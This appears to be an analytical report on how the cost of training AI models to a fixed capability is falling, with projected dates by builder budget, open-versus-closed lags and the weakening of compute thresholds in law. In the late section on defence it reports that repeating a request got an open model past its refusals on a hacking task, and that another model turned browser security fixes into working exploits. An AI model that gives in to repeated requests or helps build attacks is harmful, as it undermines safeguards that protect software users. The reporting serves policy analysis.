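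A student can still overtake a particular teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus line, and attributes much of that lead to training on outputs from unreleased versions of Opus. A developer can also distil first and then improve the student through reinforcement learning. Distillation makes the early gains cheaper, but the later gains cost the usual amount.

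The discount also depends on what the teacher's owner allows others to see. Muennighoff and colleagues could train s1 on Gemini's reasoning because Google displayed it at the time. Google later hid it, probably because it feared distillation, as Lambert suggests. Frontier companies could go further and keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. This would hinder rivals at the frontier much more than someone trying to match GPT-4, because R1 is better than GPT-4, shows its reasoning and is free to download.

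### Three prices for one capability

The cost of reaching the same capability can vary widely depending on whether the builder has a teacher and a base model. The table gives estimated computing costs for a model at about the level of R1's 32-billion-parameter student, which scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. All three estimates are based on a price of $2 per chip-hour and leave out staff and failed experiments.

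| What the builder already has | What it pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a teacher nor a base model | Pre-training and reinforcement learning, as for V3 and R1 | $5.9 million |
| A teacher | Its own pre-training, with help from the teacher's text | $1 million to $2 million |
| A teacher and a base model | Worked solutions and fine-tuning | $12,000 to $14,000 |

The first price is the cost of renting the hardware for DeepSeek's published runs, which produced a model somewhat better than the target. The second price is the least certain. It assumes that a teacher cuts the cost by a factor of 3 to 6, in line with Ho's guess and the upper limit from Olmo 3, and it excludes the cost of the teacher's text. The saving would come from using that text in pre-training as well as fine-tuning. A developer that pre-trained a model like Qwen2.5-32B in the ordinary way and used the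 teacher only for fine-tuning would spend about $5.3 million, nearly as much as with no teacher.

The third price is more than 400 times lower than the first, mainly because Alibaba paid for the base model. The lower price applies only to abilities the base model can already support. A developer that needed knowledge missing from every free model would have to pay for more pre-training, however good the teacher model was.

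Comparing s1's $19 with the cost of building a reasoning model from scratch is the same mistake as comparing R1's $294,000 with the cost of entire models. A fair comparison over time would stay within one row of the table, for example by comparing the 2025 and 2026 costs of bringing the same base model to the same score with the same teacher.

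## When different builders could afford a past frontier model

A builder can afford to train a past frontier model once the cost has fallen to the builder's budget. Suppose the model cost K when it was new, the cost falls r-fold each year and the builder can spend B. After t years the cost is K/r^t. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the wait in years:

t = ln(K/B) / ln r

For a $50 million model and a $5,000 budget, K/B is 10,000 and its natural logarithm is 9.21. The next table shows the wait at three rates. Each rate is an estimate of yearly software progress multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar.

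| Rate | Software progress assumed | Yearly fall in cost | Wait | Extra wait if the cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.57 times, from Patel and Han's small training runs | 2.3 times | 11.1 years | 10 months |
| Central | 3 times, from Ho and colleagues' study of text prediction | 4.5 times | 6.1 years | 5.5 months |
| Fast | 10 times, Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 15 times | 3.4 years | 3 months |

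Errors in the starting cost or the budget matter less than errors in the rate. If the model cost twice as much as estimated, the builder waits one more halving time. If costs fall at the slow rate instead of the central one, the wait nearly doubles.

### Starting costs

Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs cost $2 million for GPT-3 and $40 million for GPT-4. It gives no cost for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but in a separate essay it speculates that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about as much compute and cost $50 million, so $50 million is a reasonable guess for o1.

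No developer has published the cost of a 2026 frontier model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which follows Epoch AI's data to July 2026, reports that the most expensive known run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Undisclosed runs have probably cost more. If costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would reach about $700 million by mid-2026. If they grew 3.5 times a year, they would reach $2.5 billion. Cottier and colleagues forecast in 2024 that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The calculation below uses $1 billion.

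These are all amortised costs. Renting costs about twice as much, so each date comes one halving time later for a builder who rents.

### Budgets

The budgets are for one final training run, and they come mostly from what similar builders have spent.

We assume an individual can spend $5,000 on a model. The hobbyist Vergnes spent $998 on one above GPT-2's level, and a few enthusiasts could presumably afford five times that.

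We assume a university group has $50,000, which is a generous budget. The only two models in Epoch AI's records that list a university and no company cost $600 and $4,000 to train. ProtBERT-BFD, a protein model in the same records, cost $50,000, but the Technical University of Munich built it with help from Nvidia, Google and a US national laboratory.

A start-up with $5 million has more than the roughly $800,000 that AI21 Labs spent on its largest model in 2021, but only about half of the roughly $10 million that Mistral AI and Inflection AI each spent on a training run in 2023 or 2024.

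A large company or mid-sized state has $100 million to spend on training. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute spent about $10 million on Falcon-180B in 2023, and Meta spent $50 million on Llama 3.1 405B a year later. At Grok 4's price per operation, $100 million buys about 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models to have used more compute than that by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030, so budgets of this size shouldn't be rare.

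### The projected dates

The dates in the table were calculated for this report from these costs and budgets, and are not published forecasts. They apply to builders who train from scratch, without a teacher model or an existing base model. Each cell gives the year at the slow, central and fast rates, in that order. "At release" means the budget already covered the training run when the model came out, though the builder would still have needed to know how to train it.

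| Builder and budget | GPT-3 ($2 million, May 2020) | GPT-4 ($40 million, March 2023) | o1 ($50 million, September 2024) | 2026 frontier model ($1 billion, mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, $5,000 | 2027 / 2024 / 2022 | 2033 / 2029 / 2026 | 2035 / 2030 / 2028 | 2041 / 2034 / 2031 |
| University group, $50,000 | 2024 / 2022 / 2021 | 2031 / 2027 / 2025 | 2032 / 2029 / 2027 | 2038 / 2033 / 2030 |
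| Start-up, $5 million | At release | 2025 / 2024 / 2023 | 2027 / 2026 / 2025 | 2032 / 2030 / 2028 |
| Large company or mid-sized state, $100 million | At release | At release | At release | 2029 / 2028 / 2027 |

The gap between the slow and fast dates depends only on how far the budget falls short of the starting cost. It equals

ln(K/B) × (1/ln 2.3 − 1/ln 15)

which is 1.9 years for every factor of ten. The four "at release" cells don't depend on the rate at all. Three others are fairly robust, because the cost is no more than ten times the budget: a start-up matching GPT-4 or o1, and a large company matching a 2026 frontier model. In these cells, the slow and fast dates are less than two years apart.

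The individual's dates are much less reliable. A 2026 frontier model costs 200,000 times the individual's budget, and its projected dates span ten years. For GPT-4 and o1, the range is more than seven years. The university's range for the same two models is nearly six years, which is too wide to plan around a single year.

### What happened to GPT-3 and GPT-4

Some of these dates have passed, so the rates can be tested. In September 2022 the start-up MosaicML, now part of Databricks, announced that training a model of GPT-3's quality cost about $450,000. MosaicML predicted that quality from the Chinchilla scaling law, so the figure is a quoted price for reaching an expected loss, not the amount paid for a model tested against GPT-3.

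The $450,000 price is usually compared with $4.6 million, the computing company Lambda's 2020 estimate of GPT-3's cost at cloud prices (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). A fall from $4.6 million to $450,000 in about 2.3 years is a factor of 2.7 a year, a little above the slow rate. At the fast rate, the price would already have been below $9,000, so the dates the fast rate gave for an individual or a university group to match GPT-3 were wrong.

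The slow rate also agrees with more recent evidence. Starting from MosaicML's $450,000, it gives a price of about $13,000 today, close to the $16,000 or so estimated by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b and assuming software improved only twofold a year. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both assume slow progress in software, but both are well above $5,000, so an individual with that budget probably can't train a model from scratch to match GPT-3 yet.

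The cost of matching GPT-4 fell faster. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, outperformed GPT-4, and its final training run had an amortised cost of $2.7 million to $4.8 million, just within the start-up's budget in the table. The table estimates that a start-up could afford a model at GPT-4's level in 2024 at the central rate of decline and in 2025 at the slow rate. However, DeepSeek was a poor example of a start-up because it had about 150 staff and access to tens of thousands of chips.

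At the fast rate of decline, the two smallest builders should also have been able to afford a model matching GPT-4 by now, but apparently no one has trained one on either budget. The cheapest model near that level in the published records, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, would cost about $1.5 million to train at October's rental price, which is 30 times the university group's budget. A more careful projection for GPT-4 would start from DeepSeek-V3's rental cost of $5.6 million in December 2024. That moves the individual's fast date to 2027 and leaves the other two at 2029 and 2033.

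### Earlier forecasts of cheap training

Training a model of GPT-3's quality became cheaper sooner than most people expected. MosaicML polled Twitter and LinkedIn users just before its announcement, and 80% thought such a model cost more than $500,000, including about 60% who thought it cost more than $1 million.

The investment company ARK Invest seems to have made the opposite mistake. In its *Big Ideas 2023* report, it treated the fall from $4.6 million to $450,000 as a decline of 70% a year and expected that rate to continue through 2030. At that rate, a factor of 3.3 a year, training a model to GPT-3's level would cost about $3,600 in 2026 and about $30 in 2030. The 2026 figure is less than a quarter of the $16,000 estimate, although nobody has trained a model specifically to check.

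ARK later raised its rate to 75% a year, a factor of 4, and attributed roughly half of the decline to new hardware. Chips' performance per dollar would then have to about double every year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 times. ARK's main example, the doubled peak performance of Nvidia's H200 chip, is about running models, not training them. Its software example, FlashAttention, is a saving that a developer can make only once.

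Manifold, a website where users bet on future events, hosted a market called *Will it cost less than 100k USD to train and run* on whether a model would beat GPT-3 on every test in the original GPT-3 paper for under $100,000 by the end of 2024. Traders put the chance at 85%. Starting from MosaicML's price, even the slow rate of decline would have brought the cost below $100,000 by July 2024.

But it was harder to show that a particular model had done it. One trader who thought the answer was very likely yes couldn't point to a specific model. The trader's closest candidate, Meta's Llama 2 7B, took 184,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which comes to about $92,000 if each hour costs the chips' owner only $0.50. Developers rarely rerun all the old tests to prove they have matched an obsolete model, so a capability can become affordable some time before anyone shows that it has.

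Two other forecasts set limits on training time as well as cost. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that in 2027 developers would be able to train a GPT-4-level model in a minute. Traders in the Manifold market *Before 2028, will anyone train a GPT-4-level model in a minute?* gave this a 14% chance.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 3.6 × 10²² FLOP in a minute, about 1/580 of what GPT-4 needed. Software progress would make up the difference if it cut the computing needed by a factor of 3.8 each year from 2023 to the end of 2027. But a training run consists of many updates, each of which depends on the one before. To finish 100,000 updates in a minute, a run would have to complete almost 1,700 a second across more than a million chips.

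One of the market's traders pointed to a benchmark in which 11,000 H100s trained GPT-3 to a set perplexity in four minutes. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/300 of GPT-3's training compute, so the benchmark probably covered only a small part of a full run.

The other forecast, Manifold's *Will $10,000 worth of AI hardware be able to train a GPT-3*, limits training to one hour and has a deadline at the end of 2027. Traders put the chance at 16%, which looks too high. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, $10,000 worth will perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour by then. Nanochat currently needs about 15 times that much compute just to match GPT-2.

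### How a teacher or a base model changes the dates

A builder who can train on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model can afford a past frontier model sooner. If the teacher reduces the cost of broad abilities by a factor of 3 to 6, as the evidence on distillation suggests, the central dates come forward by 9 to 14 months and the slow dates by 16 to 26 months. The slow dates move more because the same saving replaces more time when progress is slow. The cost of the teacher's outputs would cancel part of this gain.

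A free base model makes a much larger difference, but for a narrower set of abilities. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student beats o1-preview in competition mathematics, and the worked solutions and fine-tuning used to produce it cost about $12,000 to $14,000. A university group could therefore have reached that level in mathematics in early 2025, four years before the group's central date for o1. An individual with $5,000 could pay for the fine-tuning if someone else published the solutions. However, the student trails o1-preview by 11 points on GPQA Diamond.

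The free models are already better than GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a builder who accepts them doesn't need to train a model to reach either level. The dates for training from scratch matter for abilities that no suitable free model has, or for builders who can't rely on a model's owner to release it.

### Whether the rate will hold

All these dates assume a constant rate, but AI may now be speeding up the research that makes training cheaper. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

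METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

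Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If compute grows no faster than before, software progress must have sped up by more than capabilities did. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that software progress is two to three times as fast as before. On a log scale, doubling the central software rate of 3x a year would make it 9x, and tripling it would make it 27x.

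If that acceleration applied to every builder from December 2026, the central estimate for when an individual could match GPT-4 would move from early 2029 to late 2027 or early 2028. The change is modest because more than half of the wait is already over. For a 2026 frontier model, nearly all of the wait is still ahead, so the central estimate would fall from about eight years to between three and five.

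This is an upper estimate of what METR's finding means for followers. METR measured progress at the frontier of one company, Anthropic, and some of the evidence comes from models it hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

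Other changes could slow the decline. Training runs for frontier language models have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. Developers should reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute growth may slow unless companies use more chips. Slower growth would reduce the gains from innovations that depend on scale and give developers fewer chances to discover methods that work only in large runs. Frontier developers are also running short of good human-written text, although a follower needs a fixed amount to reach its target.

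The price of chips is a more immediate problem for small builders. The central rate is based on computing getting 1.49 times cheaper each year, but the rent for an H100 has hardly changed since early 2024. Newer chips do give renters more performance per dollar. If they didn't, an individual couldn't afford to train a model at GPT-4's level until 2031 at the central software rate, or 2043 at the slow one. The slow dates therefore depend heavily on hardware getting cheaper.

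### Whether small builders get the same savings

A discovery at a frontier company reduces other builders' costs only if they learn about it and can use it. This can happen quickly. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and by Epoch AI's estimates, R1 used about a tenth of the compute.

DeepSeek could act on what it learned because it already had a strong base model and a large cluster. An individual or university group usually has to wait for someone to publish working code and data. Companies can also stop sharing such work. Meta, once a leading advocate of open models, has moved towards keeping its new ones closed, though it reportedly plans to offer open versions eventually.

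Secrecy may become more important as AI does more of the research. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Frontier companies therefore have the most reason to hide the improvements that might justify assuming a faster fall in training cost. They can also run many more AI researchers than small builders, so automated research could widen the efficiency gap between them.

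Even published methods may save less in small runs. At October's rental price, $5,000 buys about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/8,000 of GPT-4's training compute, and mixture-of-experts designs, for example, save less at that scale than in larger runs. The most reasonable guess for individuals and university groups is therefore a date between the slow and central ones. DeepSeek's record suggests that a well-run company with a large cluster could get there before the central date.

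### Whether the chips are available

A budget is useful only if the builder can rent enough chips for long enough. At October's $2.74 per H100-hour, the start-up's $5 million pays for about 1.8 million chip-hours, or 76,000 GPU-days. To match o1 on that budget, the start-up would run about 850 H100s for 90 days. In a shortage like the one in early 2026, it might have the money and still wait months to begin.

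Latent Space reports that MosaicML's MPT-7B, a medium-sized project, trained on 440 GPUs for 9.5 days, or 4,180 GPU-days, at a cost of about $200,000. The university group's $50,000 would buy 760 GPU-days at October's price, enough to run 64 H100s for about 12 days. The individual would get 76 GPU-days, which one eight-chip server can supply in a week and a half. Shortages can raise the price for these small builders but are unlikely to prevent their runs.

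The large company faces a different difficulty, which is getting enough chips at once. Its $100 million would buy about 1.5 million GPU-days, or 17,000 H100s for 90 days. A company usually needs a long contract or its own data centre to get a cluster of that size, and one in a country under export controls may be unable to get the chips at any price.

### Skill, data and experiments

The projected dates cover one successful run by a builder who already knows what to do. Frontier companies spend heavily to reach that point. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, says that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before betting on a long run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports. (Transformer is a newsletter about AI.)

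Followers can skip much of this work by copying what succeeded, and they can buy some of the necessary skill. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* says that the 9.5-day training run needed no human intervention, and MosaicML offered the same platform to customers.

The waiting-time formula also gives the extra delay for a builder who does need experiments. If experiments raise the total computing bill to four times the cost of the final run, the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed, the builder waits two more halving times, which is 20 months at the slow rate and 11 months at the central one. If the total were 10.4 times the cost of the final runs, as OpenAI's was in 2024, the extra delay would be 2.8 years at the slow rate and 1.6 years at the central one.

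Wages don't fall along with the cost of computing. A hobbyist may work for nothing, and a university often pays its students from other funds, but a start-up has to hire people who could work at a frontier company. Employing ten people for a year at the $330,000 each that Cottier and colleagues assumed would cost $3.3 million, leaving $1.7 million of the start-up's $5 million budget for computing. At the central rate, this would delay the start-up in matching o1 from early 2026 to late 2026.

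## What cheaper training means for defence and for compute rules

By the time a small developer can afford to train a model as capable as a past frontier model, the largest developers have trained stronger ones. Their lead gives defenders time to prepare, although a few capabilities may be so dangerous that no lead would help. Cheaper training also weakens laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

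### Why the largest developers usually get there first

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) introduced the access and performance effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, a paper on what happens when AI systems need less data. One of their examples is deepfakes, which are faked videos of real people. A deepfake program that needed thousands of hours of video of its target would do little harm, but by 2020 a program could work from 32 frames. They concluded that the net effect on misuse depends on how much defences improve at the same time.

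Pilz and colleagues applied the same idea to computing. In their model, an investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and software turns those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips (higher f_h) and better software (higher f_a) each make a given level of performance cheaper to reach (the access effect) and let a given budget buy more performance (the performance effect).

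Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train the first model with some dangerous capability, and the cost then falls 4.5-fold a year. After two years, a builder with $50 million can train such a model. By then, $1 billion buys about 20 times as much training as the capability requires, so the company is still well ahead even if it never raised its budget. Large developers therefore usually discover a dangerous capability before smaller ones reach it.

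Specialised models can be an exception. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, an early version of Google DeepMind's protein predictor, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A small group could build a similar tool before any large company did, and that tool could help someone design a biological weapon.

A lead also loses its value once extra performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one has almost no added benefit. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a tiny lead can decide who wins.

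### How far behind a small builder falls

Frontier developers keep raising their budgets, which widens the gap. Suppose frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, software progress is 3-fold and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year. The frontier's effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing, then grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3). A builder with a constant budget gains only 4.5-fold (3 × 1.5). In a year, that builder makes as much progress as the frontier makes in

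ln 4.5 / ln 15 = 0.56 years

or 6.7 months, and so falls about 5 months further behind. If software progress were 10-fold a year, the builder would fall 3.7 months further behind each year, and at 1.57-fold, 7 months.

The wait to match each new frontier model lengthens even faster. Under the same assumptions, frontier spending grows 3.3-fold a year while the cost of a fixed capability falls 4.5-fold, so a model released a year later takes this builder almost 10 months longer to match, counting from its release.

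A follower whose budget grows as fast as the leader's stays behind by a constant amount of time. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would trail by ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about 10 months.

The measured lags of Chinese and open-weight developers, whose budgets do grow, are mostly shorter than that. Epoch AI used its capabilities index to compare the best Chinese models with the best American ones, and the best open models with the best closed ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning developers can't see the questions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only hacking ability, as did an October study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

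| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
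| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, leading open models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure for 2026 is generous to open models, because Epoch AI counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score makes the lag six months. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't release all their best models.

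One case shows that a developer following the leader may need far less compute to reach a similar capability level. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index in January 2026, less than six months after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

Distillation and copied methods could explain why followers are closer behind than the calculation predicts. Faster software progress could also explain it. At 10-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute would trail by only 7 months. The measured lags can't distinguish between these explanations.

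The lag may not stay this short. In Epoch AI's essay on distillation, Anson Ho thinks Chinese companies are unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building far larger data centres and export controls limit China's supply of chips. Smuggled or rented chips could partly offset these advantages, and China may eventually make enough chips of its own.

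### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that small builders will end up with nearly the same capabilities as large ones. They start from a scaling law for the best loss a developer can reach with effective compute C:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

They then compare two builders who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One keeps that budget, while the other raises it 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from yearly gains of 2.8-fold in software and 1.4-fold in hardware. The next table applies their formula and also shows how far behind, in time, the builder with the fixed budget falls.

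| Years | Larger builder's budget | Small builder's lag | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 6 months | 0.12 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 1.4 years | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 4.8 years | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 7.2 years | 0.03 |

The difference in loss between the two builders peaks after about three years and then shrinks, because neither can get below 1.7. Even while that difference shrinks, the small builder takes longer and longer to catch up to each level the other has reached.

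A small difference in loss can still matter a lot. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of ordinary text, for example, so a model that has learned it may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their result holds for reinforcement learning, in which models can learn skills that people don't have, or for contests between AI systems. Among real models, they found that those that were cheap to run were catching up with the best ones, but the gap seemed constant or growing when they compared models by size.

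A more qualified follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap may never close. For example, a smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program no longer helps against people, though it still helps against other programs.

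### From lower costs to more actors

The safety argument about falling training costs has four premises:

1. Some capabilities are dangerous at an absolute level, however much better other people's models are.
2. The cost of training a model with such a capability keeps falling.
3. As the cost falls, more people and organisations can build one.
4. Some of them will misuse it or lose control of it.

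If all four are true, governments have more and more actors to watch or defend against. Suppose each actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. With 10 actors, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1%. With 1,000 actors it is 63%.

The claim about absolute danger is the most open to dispute. Fogelson and colleagues think it fits some cases, such as a model that can reliably guide a novice through key steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. Once a model can do this, further improvement may add little harm. But other harms depend on how many targets an attacker can reach, or on whether the attacker adapts faster than the defender. In those cases, the defender's model matters too.

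The cost of training a model to a fixed capability level is falling, but the number of actors able to train one grows more slowly than the number who can afford to, because training also requires skill and data.

Open models can spread a capability much faster than falling training costs do. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. The safeguards on open models are also weak. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but repeating the request a few times got around the refusals. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro got less far.

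Most would-be attackers need only wait a few months for someone to release an open model, rather than years until they could train their own. The cost of training determines how many organisations could release such a model, and so how many a government would have to dissuade or stop.

### Whether defenders can use the delay

The best argument for defence is that the first to have a dangerous capability can use it to prepare. A company whose model finds software flaws can have them fixed before weaker models find the same ones. Pilz and colleagues add that a large developer can run many more copies of its model than an attacker can, which helps even if the attacker's model is equally good.

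Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Safeguards had blocked American frontier models from helping.

Defenders may have little time to prepare, however. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A software company can fix many flaws in four months, but its customers also have to install the fixes. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

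Published security fixes can even help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The argument that attackers have the advantage is strongest in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not quickly find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker model. Governments can still restrict the physical inputs an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment.

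Defenders couldn't rely on a model that its own developer can't control, and a careful company might stop development while others caught up. A pause would allow time to solve the control problem, but falling training costs would shorten that time.

The two sides are therefore right about different capabilities. A lead of several months helps in computer security if defenders act quickly to find and fix the flaws that attackers look for. It protects much less against a weapon that has no ready countermeasure.

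### How compute thresholds go out of date

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a since-revoked Biden executive order used 10²⁶, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ and applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

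A fixed compute threshold covers less over time because software progress reduces the compute needed for each capability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ after ln 10 / ln 3 years, or about 25 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example in which a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

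| Yearly software progress | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute after three years for a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 5.1 years | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10²³ |

A model below the EU's compute threshold can already outscore one above it. Kimi K2.5, which was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is below the threshold, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, which was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is above it.

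A threshold in dollars goes out of date even sooner, because chips get cheaper too. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year, training a model as capable as a $100 million one costs $10 million after about 18 months.

Developers can also stay below a threshold without waiting for training to need less compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). None of the rules that *Beyond Training* reviewed imposes duties based on the compute a model uses after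 training.

### Changing the number

Lawmakers have to lower a compute threshold over time if they want it to keep covering a fixed dangerous capability. If they want it to cover only the most advanced models, they have to raise it as more models pass the old number, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

The EU can make such changes fairly quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the European Commission can change the threshold and add other measures through delegated acts, without passing a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the law.

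Proposals for international agreements differ from one another far more than existing laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The table lists these four by lead author, with what a training run at the limit would cost at October's H100 rental price.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Cost of a run at the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
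| Scher | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | $1.9 million |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | $19 million |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | $1.9 billion |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | $1.9 billion |

A lower limit lasts longer but affects many more people. If a dangerous capability took as much compute to train as Grok 4, threefold software progress a year would bring it below the threshold of Scher's ban in 5.7 years, and tenfold progress would do so in 2.7. The limits of 10²⁷ FLOP wouldn't cover it at all, although a developer would need a licence or monitoring. But a run at Scher's lower limit costs about $19,000, so the rules would also apply to university groups.

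Other critics want to rely less on compute. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Toward a Global Regime* counters that tests of a finished model can't reveal every danger, whereas governments can check compute before a training run begins. *Beyond Training* takes a middle position and would use a threshold only to pick out models for closer examination. This use seems the most defensible, because a badly set threshold does less harm if it only triggers an examination than if it decides whether a model is legal.

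### Whether only centralised surveillance would suffice

If some capabilities are too dangerous for anyone to have and training keeps getting cheaper, central monitoring of all large-scale computing may seem the only way to prevent disaster. Peter Barnett of MIRI describes such a system in *The Closing Window*. Governments would ban training runs above a limit, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chip production. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and check that other countries did the same.

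Barnett argues that governments should preserve the option of such controls while most chips are still in relatively few large data centres. This argument supports early preparation better than it supports the claim that nothing else would work. That claim holds only if a capability is so dangerous that one actor could cause unacceptable harm despite better defences and controls on physical materials. Some biological weapons or an uncontrollable AI system might be that dangerous, but most hacking isn't.

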